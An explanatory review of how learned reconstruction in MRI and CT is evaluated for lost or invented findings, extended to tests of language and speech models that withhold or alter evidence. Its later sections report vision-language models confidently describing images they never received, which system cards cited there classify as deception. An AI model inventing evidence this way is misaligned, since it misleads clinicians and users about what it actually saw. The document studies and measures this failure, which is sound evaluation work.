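Software can show that part of a reconstruction differs from the full scan, but not whether the difference would change a diagnosis. To find out, researchers run reader studies, in which radiologists interpret, under controlled conditions, images made by different methods. Many of these studies mainly assess how good the images look. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) covers 93 studies of commercial AI tools for faster MRI. Of these, 94% assessed visual quality, but only 29% clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions, which are probably the easiest to lose. Haller et al. asked the vendors for the studies, so unfavourable results may be missing.

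### How to design a reader study

A reader study needs two versions of each patient's scan, one accelerated and one full. Creating the accelerated version by deleting data from the full scan guarantees that both show the same anatomy at the same moment. Scanning the patient twice is closer to what a hospital would do, because faster settings can also change the contrast of the image. But the patient may move between the two scans, so a small lesion may show up in only one.

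Readers should see the full scan eventually, but not at first. If both images are on the screen, a lesion in one shows the reader where to look in the other, and a faint trace may then seem good enough. A radiologist in a clinic would have no such help. But if nobody ever consults the full scan, a realistic false structure will pass as anatomy. One way to meet both needs is as follows:

1. Each reader interprets every patient twice, in sessions several weeks apart, with the accelerated version in one session and the full scan in the other. The order is random, and the reader does not know which method produced the image.
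2. The reader marks the position of every suspected lesion and gives each a confidence score.
3. A separate panel decides which lesions are real, using biopsies, other types of scan or later examinations.
4. Other radiologists compare the two versions side by side and record every structure that appears in only one.
5. Some readers interpret the full scans a second time. This measures how often they change their minds about identical images, which would otherwise look like an effect of the reconstruction.

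In *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 33 studies and judged one to be at high risk of bias because its readers compared the two reconstructions side by side and knew which was which. Such readers may favour the method they expect to be better, and their opinion of one image can influence their opinion of the next.

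Readers need to mark where they see each lesion because a yes-or-no diagnosis can hide two errors. If a reconstruction erases a tumour on the left and adds one on the right, a reader who answers "cancer" gives the right diagnosis despite missing the real tumour and mistaking the false one for real.

The choice of patients determines which errors can appear. Obvious lesions remain visible in most reconstructions, so the study needs patients with subtle ones. It also needs patients without disease, in whom any reported lesion is a false alarm, and patients who differ from those in the network's training data. Ursprung and colleagues flagged studies that included only patients with lesions already visible on conventional MRI. Selecting patients this way favours the conventional scan, which cannot have missed any of those lesions.

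Detecting rare errors also requires many patients. If a method invents a structure in a proportion $p$ of scans, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patients is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, a study of 30 patients has a 74% chance of seeing none. If no false structure appears in $n$ patients, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 patients with no false structures. In the prostate review, the median study of T2-weighted imaging, the main type of scan for prostate anatomy, tested 46 people. If a study of that size found no false structures, the true rate could still be about 6.5%.

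### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The fastMRI challenge of 2020 was an early large contest in which radiologists judged how well reconstructions showed disease. In the 2019 contest they had judged overall image quality. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers released 6,405 full brain scans for developing and testing methods, and released only undersampled data for another 894. Eight groups sent in 19 submissions across three tracks, which covered fourfold acceleration, eightfold acceleration, and fourfold acceleration on scanners from manufacturers not in the training data.

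The organisers used SSIM to choose three finalists in each track. A neuroradiologist then picked six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The abnormalities were subtler in the fourfold cases than in the eightfold cases. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience ranked the finalists on each case by how well they showed the abnormality, using the full scan as the reference. They did not know which team had produced which image. They also scored artefacts, sharpness and contrast relative to noise.

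The radiologists could see the full scan, which made invented or altered anatomy easier to notice. But the contest could not measure how often a radiologist without the full scan would miss a lesion, and a reconstruction could rank first even if every finalist had lost the abnormality. The eightfold cases were also easier, so the results understate how much worse eightfold acceleration is.

The organisers chose the finalists by SSIM, so the radiologists never saw the other methods. One team lost about 0.3 of its SSIM score because it made the air around the head almost black, although the air has no clinical importance. When the organisers later recalculated the scores without most of the background, that team still would not have reached the final, but another team would have reached it in the track for unfamiliar scanners.

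Among the finalists, the image with the highest SSIM also got the radiologists' best ranking in 16 of the 18 cases. SSIM and the radiologists' rankings differed on second and third place at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration, where the SSIM scores were nearly equal (0.960 and 0.959 at fourfold). The radiologists also disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the agreement between their rankings averaged 0.46 at fourfold, 0.39 at eightfold and 0.78 on the unfamiliar scanners, where the differences between methods were clearer.

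However, high-scoring images still contained false anatomy. In one fourfold case, reconstructions from two of the three finalists showed a few false vessels between a region of magnetic distortion and the wall of a ventricle. In other cases, a network turned an abnormality into what looked like a normal brain fold or vessel. In at least one image, one stage of the network seemed to create an artefact that later stages turned into normal-looking anatomy. A radiologist might look again at a false vessel but would have no reason to re-examine a lesion that looks like a normal fold.

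Several radiologists said that none of the images in the eightfold track, or in the track for unfamiliar scanners, would be acceptable. Muckley and colleagues did not count the hallucinations, and the 18 selected cases could not have given a reliable rate. Muckley and colleagues recommend confirming the results on scans that are actually accelerated, because deleting data after a full scan does not reproduce every change in the signal that acceleration causes.

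### Lost and false findings in clinical scans

Later reports describe similar errors in commercial products. Deep Resolve Boost, from the scanner manufacturer Siemens Healthineers, uses neural networks to reconstruct undersampled MRI data. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man whose painful hip was scanned with and without it. The conventional scan showed an intact joint. The accelerated scan showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect, and the researchers judged both findings to be false.

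The accelerated scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes 3 seconds. The acceleration factor rose from 2 to 3, the scanner measured the signal once instead of twice, and each pixel covered less than a quarter of the area. All three changes make the raw image noisier, and the network had to compensate for that. Because so many settings changed at once, the case does not prove that the network alone created the defect. Nobody inspected the cartilage surgically either, so the diagnosis depends on the conventional scan being correct.

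Haller et al. suggest that radiologists can often recognise a hallucination because it appears in only one slice or one type of image. But the false cartilage damage ran through at least 11 consecutive images, so checking the neighbouring slices would not have shown that it was false.

Haller et al. also show a patient whose probable small brain metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere) were visible on a standard scan, seemed to disappear on an accelerated follow-up, and reappeared on a later standard scan. If the accelerated scan had been the last one, doctors could have concluded that treatment had worked. In another patient, an accelerated scan of the spine showed what might have been a tumour, but a standard scan several days later was normal. For this patient, the researchers suspect that the faster scan settings, rather than the network, changed the contrast of the fluid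 around the nerves.

They conclude that hallucinations remain poorly studied but are probably rare at the twofold to fourfold acceleration that most commercial products use. This is plausible because the prior has less missing data to fill in at lower acceleration, but it is a judgement rather than a measured rate. They also write that hallucinations have not been reported with commercial tools under recommended protocols. The hip scan used a commercial tool at threefold acceleration, so whether that is true depends on which protocols count as recommended.

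The concern extends to CT, where lowering the radiation dose makes the data noisier. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) warns that learned reconstruction can hide subtle findings or create false structures at very low doses or strong settings, and that evidence on diagnostic accuracy is still limited.

### The prostate study

Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) used an AI lesion detector in place of radiologists in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, because hallucinations are uncommon and large reader studies are expensive. They had scans from 1,535 patients at three Dutch hospitals and kept 306 for the final test. They simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration, then reconstructed the images with either a plain inverse Fourier transform or a U-Net. The detector had to find lesions that expert radiologists had outlined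 as likely cancers.

The detection score in the table is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity (the share of real lesions found) against false positives per patient. The curve runs from 0.1 to 2.5 false positives, so a perfect detector would score 2.4. Dividing a score by 2.4 gives the average sensitivity over that range.

| Images | SSIM | Detection score | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
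| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fourfold, Fourier transform | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Fourfold, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Eightfold, Fourier transform | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Eightfold, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

The study's main finding, better visual quality but worse diagnosis, combines two comparisons. The U-Net's images had higher SSIM than the plain reconstruction of the same data, but detection was worse on them than on the full scan. The U-Net made the images look much more like the full scan but recovered little of the lost diagnostic performance. Detection was slightly better than with the plain reconstruction, but the difference was not statistically significant at either acceleration.

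When the researchers scored whole patients instead of lesions, fourfold acceleration mainly increased false alarms. At the threshold they chose, the detector identified 84% of the patients with likely cancer, whether it used the full scans or the U-Net images. But it wrongly flagged 46% of the other patients on the U-Net images, compared with 25% on the full scans.

It is uncertain whether radiologists would have made the same mistakes. Van Lohuizen and colleagues had trained the detector on full scans and did not retrain it, so that it could not learn to ignore hallucinations. An unfamiliar texture could therefore have confused the detector where a person would have seen the lesion correctly. In their review, Ursprung and colleagues found that learned reconstruction impaired AI detectors trained on conventional scans more than it impaired human readers.

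One radiologist checked 30 cases, the 15 with the largest changes in the detector's output and the 15 with the smallest. Agreement on which reconstructions were inconsistent with the full scan had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2 at fourfold acceleration, not clearly better than chance, and 0.4 at eightfold. The researchers also simulated the raw data from finished images, and the radiologists' outlines came from the original examinations, not from biopsies. The study is good evidence that SSIM can improve without a matching gain in detection, but weaker evidence about how many cancers a radiologist would miss.

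### Studies that favour learned reconstruction

Many later studies found that learned reconstruction preserved or improved image quality. One of the larger ones, *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI* (2025), scanned 166 patients with both a conventional sequence and a faster one that used learned reconstruction. Three readers rated the overall quality of the faster sequence's images higher and found fewer artefacts in them.

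*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* (Lyo, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested Siemens' Deep Resolve software on 26 patients, with 113 pairs of scans of the brain, spine and other areas. The average scan time fell from 111 to 54 seconds. Four readers who did not know which image was which compared each pair on a scale where 3 meant no preference and 5 a strong preference for the Deep Resolve image. The average score was 3.56 overall, 3.33 for diagnostic quality and 3.07 for artefacts.

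The readers agreed poorly, with scores between 0.06 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lyo and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods are functionally equivalent. But inconsistent ratings can also hide a real difference, and the readers did not have to find any lesions.

In *Visual assessment of AI-reconstructed knee MRI*, Ghotra, Buttex and colleagues (2026) found that Deep Resolve Boost cut the scan time by 37% and produced images that three experienced radiographers generally rated higher. They scanned ten healthy volunteers, who had no known lesions for the software to erase. The radiographers rated each image without a reference and did not have to report suspected injuries, so a convincing false injury could have gone unrecorded.

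Two studies measured lesion detection directly. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, had three readers look for 117 metastases in scans from 47 patients. Each reader saw two reconstructions of each patient's scan, at least a week apart. One came from an older learned method and the other from super-resolution software, which sharpens the image as well as removing noise. The average detection score was 0.797 with the older method and 0.842 with the new software. Sensitivity did not change significantly for any reader, and one reader found fewer lesions with the new software (92 instead of 95). All three raised fewer false alarms, which probably explains much of the gain.

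Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images*, had earlier tested the same software on microbleeds, tiny deposits left by bleeding in the brain. They used a separate, more sensitive scan to decide which microbleeds were real, so that decision did not depend on either reconstruction. The detection score rose from 0.645 to 0.690, and the three readers' combined total of false alarms fell from 88 to 66. Even with the new software, two of the readers found fewer than half of the 46 microbleeds.

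Both studies had stronger designs than a preference test, but each compared two learned reconstructions of the same data. They show that one network can be better than another, but they didn't test whether a network can replace a longer scan.

The prostate review provides more direct evidence on that question. Ursprung and colleagues found 13 studies that tested whether learned reconstruction changed PI-RADS scores, which radiologists use to grade how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. Most reported good agreement with conventional images or no significant difference. In one study, readers diagnosed lesions in the prostate's transition zone about as well when the scan was accelerated threefold.

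The review could not combine the results on diagnosis, because only one study gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. For image quality on T2-weighted scans, the pooled difference was 0.49 standard deviations in favour of learned reconstruction, but the confidence interval ran from −0.39 to 1.39. The studies also differed so much that a single average means little. The pooled result therefore does not prove that learned reconstruction improves image quality or that the methods are equivalent.

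There is even less evidence about patient outcomes. A 2025 systematic review, *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, found no study that had prospectively shown an effect of reconstruction from raw data on these outcomes.

### Why the measures disagree

Preference ratings, detection accuracy and counts of false structures can lead to different conclusions about the same images. Suppose radiologists read scans from 200 patients, 100 with one lesion each and 100 with none.

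| | Full scan | Learned reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Real lesions found | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms caused by noise | 20 | 8 |
| False alarms caused by invented structures | 0 | 6 |
| All false alarms | 20 | 14 |

The readers would probably prefer the learned images, which are less noisy. They would also detect lesions more accurately, finding as many with fewer false alarms. But the network has added six lesions that do not appear in the full scan. A hospital might still accept that trade-off if it knew about the added lesions.

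The network may also have erased five real lesions and revealed five others that noise had obscured, which would leave the total number found equal. The usual statistical test for paired readings, which Asari and colleagues used for sensitivity, compares these two numbers and would find no difference. A study should therefore report how many lesions were visible only on the full scan and how many only on the reconstruction, as well as the totals.

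Preference ratings are the most likely to miss a realistic error, because a false structure can look as sharp as a real one. They also depend on which features the reader values. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* (2026), two neuroradiologists generally rated the learned images as sharper, but the more experienced one preferred conventional images for detail inside the tissue. Their confidence in detecting lesions did not differ significantly. Higher confidence would not have shown that the images were accurate, since a reader can be confident that there is no lesion when the reconstruction has erased one.

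Detection studies come closer to measuring how well images serve their clinical purpose, but only for the disease the readers are looking for. In a search for tumours, a false vessel would affect the score only if a reader mistook it for a tumour. The score also depends on how the researchers decided which lesions were real. If they relied on the full scan alone, a real lesion visible only in the reconstruction would count as a false alarm.

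A simple count of false structures would include the vessel but give it the same weight as a false tumour. A count of additions alone would also miss erased lesions, and blurring can make a lesion hard to see without adding or removing anything. Someone also has to check each difference against the full scan, which has its own noise and artefacts.

All three measures can miss small changes in size. Haller et al. cite a study of patients with multiple sclerosis in which software measured the brain as 0.9% smaller on accelerated scans than on standard ones, and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, as 4% larger. Healthy brains shrink by about 1% a year, so switching to accelerated scans between two visits could look like nearly a year of shrinkage.

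## Testing a language model by withholding the evidence

An evaluator can find out what a language model takes from its training by withholding the evidence that a question depends on. For example, the evaluator might ask which fracture an X-ray shows without sending the X-ray. The model should answer that it received no image. If it describes a fracture instead, the description can only come from what it learned in training and the wording of the question. The equivalent test in medical imaging would be to run the reconstruction software with no scan data from the patient.

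### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They call a response a "mirage" if it describes a missing image without expressing any doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to material it was given.

The Phantom-0 test set has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates and satellite pictures. In the main test, models received each question with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the percentage of responses that did neither. It therefore includes refusals to give medical advice that don't meet either criterion, and excludes invented descriptions hedged with a word like "possibly".

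The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they confidently described missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave an exact count of 98 people for a missing photograph of a crowd.

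The wording of the prompt strongly affected the mirage rate. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models had mirage rates of 90% to 100%. Models detected missing images more often on the companies' chat websites than through the programming interfaces used in the tests, but the difference seemed to disappear when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". That line was false, but a failed upload could create the same situation.

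The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, including melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. Asadi and colleagues see this as a bias towards disease. The bias may partly be a reasonable inference, since people who ask for a diagnosis are more likely than average to be ill, but that doesn't justify describing a mole when no image was provided.

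### How much accuracy survives without images

The second measure, the mirage score, uses ordinary benchmarks with known answers:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 65.5% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, when given the images and 43.9% without them. Its mirage score, the second figure divided by the first, is 67%. Four models averaged mirage scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks.

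Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. GPT-5.1, for example, answered 43.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and gained 21.6 percentage points with them. However, counts elsewhere in the paper give two exceptions, possibly because they come from different runs. Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of MedXpertQA-MM correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, it went from 32.1% to 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points.

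The comparison also does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, had only yes-or-no questions in this test. If half the answers are yes, random guessing gets 50%, and perfect use of the images could add only 50 points. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing gets 20%. Subtracting that 20% from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers its mirage score from 67% to 52%.

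Most of these benchmarks also included the instruction that models "MUST select exactly one answer", which gave them little opportunity to report a missing image. The mirage score therefore measures how well a model can answer a benchmark from its text alone. The mirage rate on Phantom-0 is better evidence of whether a model reports that the image is missing.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

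To see how well a model could do from text alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images. They used 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, then tested the model on questions held back from the public. It beat every frontier model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers before this training.

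This is strong evidence against the benchmark as a test of reading X-rays, because the questions and answer options contain enough clues for a system to outscore radiologists without an image. The higher score is not evidence that the small model knows more about chests than a radiologist does, because the model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not.

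The result also doesn't show that frontier models ignore X-rays. A model that can guess an answer from the question may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images.

They did find signs that answering without an image involves more than deliberate guessing. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was lower with this notice in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. The researchers suggest that the model works in two modes. But they tested one model with one wording, and the notice also asked for a written reason, so the cause is uncertain. Even so, a benchmark designer who finds guessable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

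Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the cause of mirages inside two open models. They propose that some mirages come from textual bias, where the model answers directly from patterns in language, and others from a "spurious image", where it builds an internal representation of visual content that isn't there. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations could partly separate mirage-like responses from others. For one model, a classifier that compared matched pairs was right 97.4% of the time on VQA-RAD but only 71.0% on MedXpertQA. They treat such differences as a hint of two mechanisms and leave causal tests to later work. The labels are also uncertain, because they called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. That could also happen if the model guessed correctly without the image and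 read the image correctly when it had it.

### Removing the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. An evaluator runs every model without images, discards each question that any model answered correctly, and then compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. The table shows accuracy with images before and after this filtering.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
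|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM after filtering. They were then about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, so chance could explain both swaps.

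The low scores on MicroVQA are more informative. By construction, every model scored 0% on the remaining questions when the images were withheld, and GPT-5.1 reached only 15.4% with them. Either it kept to the wrong answers that the text suggested or it could not interpret the images, but the test doesn't show which.

B-Clean also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. Three models choosing at random among five options would cause it to remove 49% of the questions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, checked this with five other models and 4,751 questions from ten datasets. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but random guessing would have produced 70%. For yes-or-no questions, the figures were 86% and 97%. The only clear result was on the remaining open-ended questions,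 where at least one model was right on 17.5% and a random guess is almost never right. A large share of removed questions is therefore weak evidence that a multiple-choice benchmark's answers can be worked out without the images.

### Results from other models

OpenAI had already published similar tests of its own models, using questions from the CharXiv chart benchmark with the images removed. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the earlier model o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on requests with important content missing and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

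The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates for two later models:

| Required format of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as only a whole number | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 following format instructions more strictly, since an output restricted to a whole number cannot indicate that the chart is missing. But the rate also rose when the instructions were lenient. OpenAI classifies these responses as deception, although an invented answer isn't necessarily dishonest.

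OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported a related weakness in health conversations. GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking questions when information might be missing.

Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older ones such as Llama 4 Scout. Without the image, the models gave a substantive answer to an average of 86% of MicroVQA questions but only 33% of questions about text in photographs. The results for GPT-5.5 are hard to interpret because 79% of its responses without images and 38% of its responses with images were empty. An empty response does not show that the model detected that the image was missing, and the limit of 128 output tokens may have cut some answers off.

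The same method works for text. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes how Anthropic tests its Claude models on 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and on another 500 that require tools the model does not have.

### Training a model to notice the gap

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to prevent mirages. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. If $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image, the extra penalty for ignoring the image is at least

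$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the average uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores the image loses 1 bit of information per question if half the answers are yes, but only 0.29 bits if 95% are yes. If the training data contain no examples with missing images, training never penalises the model for describing an image that isn't there.

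Their remedy is to add such cases to the training data. The model trains on each question with the correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and learns to decline to answer in the last three cases. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the figures for the trained model are averages over four training runs.

| Test | Before training | After training |
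|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an unrelated image | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failure to answer with the correct image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model almost stopped describing blank images, but it also withheld more answers that it should have given. It still had difficulty with a wrong image of the same kind, which in a hospital could be another patient's X-ray.

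The training also generalized poorly to kinds of missing evidence it didn't cover. In a separate experiment, training with only correct and blank images eliminated mirages for blank images, but the mirage rate was still 92% for both kinds of wrong image. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about a correct image left an overall mirage rate of 77%. Evaluators should therefore test several kinds of missing evidence, because a model that passes on one kind can fail on another.

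The automated judges overestimated these rates. In a sample weighted to match the full set of responses, people identified mirages in 25% of responses, the researchers' judge in 39%, and a judge using the wording from Asadi and colleagues in 49%. Most of the excess came from responses to wrong images. The judges agreed well with people on blank images, which are closer to the missing images in Phantom-0.

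### Speech recognisers and silence

Speech recognition interprets a physical signal, as MRI does, but its prior concerns which words tend to follow each other, as in a chatbot. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, sometimes writes fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained unsupported content and that roughly 38% of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements. The problem was more common in recordings with long pauses.

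Later researchers measured hallucination with recordings that contain no speech. The correct transcript is empty, so *Calm-Whisper* (2025) defines the hallucination rate as the share of recordings for which the software writes any text. Lucky guesses can't lower this rate, because any invented sentence is wrong.

How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on the recordings. For the same version, Whisper large-v3, Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40.3% on non-speech sounds, and the invented text often resembled subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% on another set of recordings, which adjusting the model's internal activations reduced to 27.3%. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports 61.9% on silence, which retraining cut to 2.4%.

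Non-speech tests must be paired with tests on real speech, since a recogniser that never wrote anything would get a perfect score. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* describes an existing version that wrote text for only 16.7% of silent recordings but deleted 58% of repeated speech. The retrained version avoided most of this trade-off. It recovered 82.7% of phrases that were actually spoken, up from 69.8%, while its word error rate on a standard speech test rose by only half a percentage point.

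Real recordings usually mix speech and silence. To study this, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech, producing 416,000 test files. The spoken words in each recording stay the same, so an evaluator can check whether the added sound introduces new text.

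If the microphone was working, a silent recording is good evidence that nobody spoke, so a transcript with an invented sentence contradicts the data or, in imaging terms, is inconsistent with the measurements. A missing image, however, provides no data to contradict, so a consistency check cannot detect an invented description of it.

### Legitimate guesses and ambiguous evidence

A model can legitimately answer some medical questions correctly without the image, because many questions include the patient's history, and a doctor could often name the likeliest diagnosis from that alone. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, images raised accuracy on MedXpertQA by only 1.2 percentage points on average. A model that names a diagnosis as likely from the history has made a legitimate inference, but it has invented evidence if it supports that diagnosis with a shadow on a scan it never received.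 An evaluator should therefore record separately whether the answer is correct, whether the response mentions the missing image, and whether it describes visual details.

Models are harder to test with ambiguous evidence than with missing evidence. When a file is missing, everyone can agree that the model should report it. A blurred scan may show a large fracture clearly and a small one not at all, so the right response depends on the question. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred correct images, the rate at which one version of their trained model withheld answers rose from 22% to 75%. This suggests that the training carried over to poor images, but it doesn't show whether the model declined at the right point.

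Withholding the evidence also cannot show whether a model's training overrides evidence it has. A reconstruction method might return (8, 2) for a patient nobody has scanned, and still return the correct image once it receives enough measurements. A language model might likewise invent the contents of a missing report but read a real one accurately. To find out, an evaluator has to supply evidence that conflicts with what the model learned, for example by altering a document.

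## Testing a language model by changing the evidence

An evaluator can ask a language model the same question in separate conversations and change only the document supplied. What the model learned in training stays the same, so any consistent change in the answer must come from the document. Iagaru and colleagues did something similar when they edited brain slices and reconstructed both versions, but their edits hardly affected the measurements. An altered name in a document is fully present in the model's input, so if the answer stays the same, the model did not use the new evidence.

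A model that keeps its old answer can still be correct, because the altered document is usually false. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to score answers against the document or the real world.

### From swapped names to graded errors

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name. One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The altered version named Taiwan, but when asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

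$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions that get the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share that get the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20% of questions, the substitute to 50% and some other answer to 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The formula leaves out the other answers, so the ratio can be low even when the change mostly leads the model to give other answers.

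After the passage was altered, a model trained on general questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. This share rose with model size. Some errors may have come from the test, since people found the intended answer in only 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the reliance on memory. This improved results because the document's answer counted as right, but it could also make a model easier to mislead.

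*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) instead scored answers against real-world facts. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, and altered the answers in the documents by different amounts. For example, the original document gives the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It correctly changed its answer to 30 mg when the document gave 30 mg, and wrongly changed it to 45 mg when the document gave 45 mg. It kept its answer of 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

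The benchmark separates context bias, where a model follows a wrong document although its own answer was right, from prior bias, where it keeps its own wrong answer although the document was right. GPT-4o showed context bias in 60.8% of cases where only its own answer was right, and prior bias in only 4.1% of cases where only the document was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 31.3% and 4.2%. Only two of the six models overrode correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's summary gives that figure for models in general. Models followed a document more often when its answer was close to their own, and when they had given their own answer a low probability.

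### Four versions of each question

GRACE, which Pham Van and Tran published in October 2026, uses facts from the public database Wikidata as the context. Each question comes with four versions of these facts. The last column of the table shows the four versions for a question about the children of the musician Fela Kuti.

| Version | What the context contains | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The correct facts | Femi Kuti is his child |
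| Broken | The same facts with one needed for the answer removed | No child listed |
| Wrong branch | A false answer in place of the true one | George Washington is his child |
| Competing | Both the true and the false answer | Both listed |

The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with answers checked against the real world. A method that gets 50% of questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines 20% scores 20, and one that always declines scores 0.

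Pham Van and Tran ran thirteen methods on 675 questions, using two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B, though four of the methods ran only on Llama. The table shows a selection. The plain reader answers in a single step, with a prompt that treats neither the context nor the model's knowledge as automatically authoritative. Astute RAG starts from the model's own knowledge, and GenRead ignores the context.

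| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader, Qwen | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Astute RAG, Qwen | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead, Qwen | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Plain reader, Llama | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |

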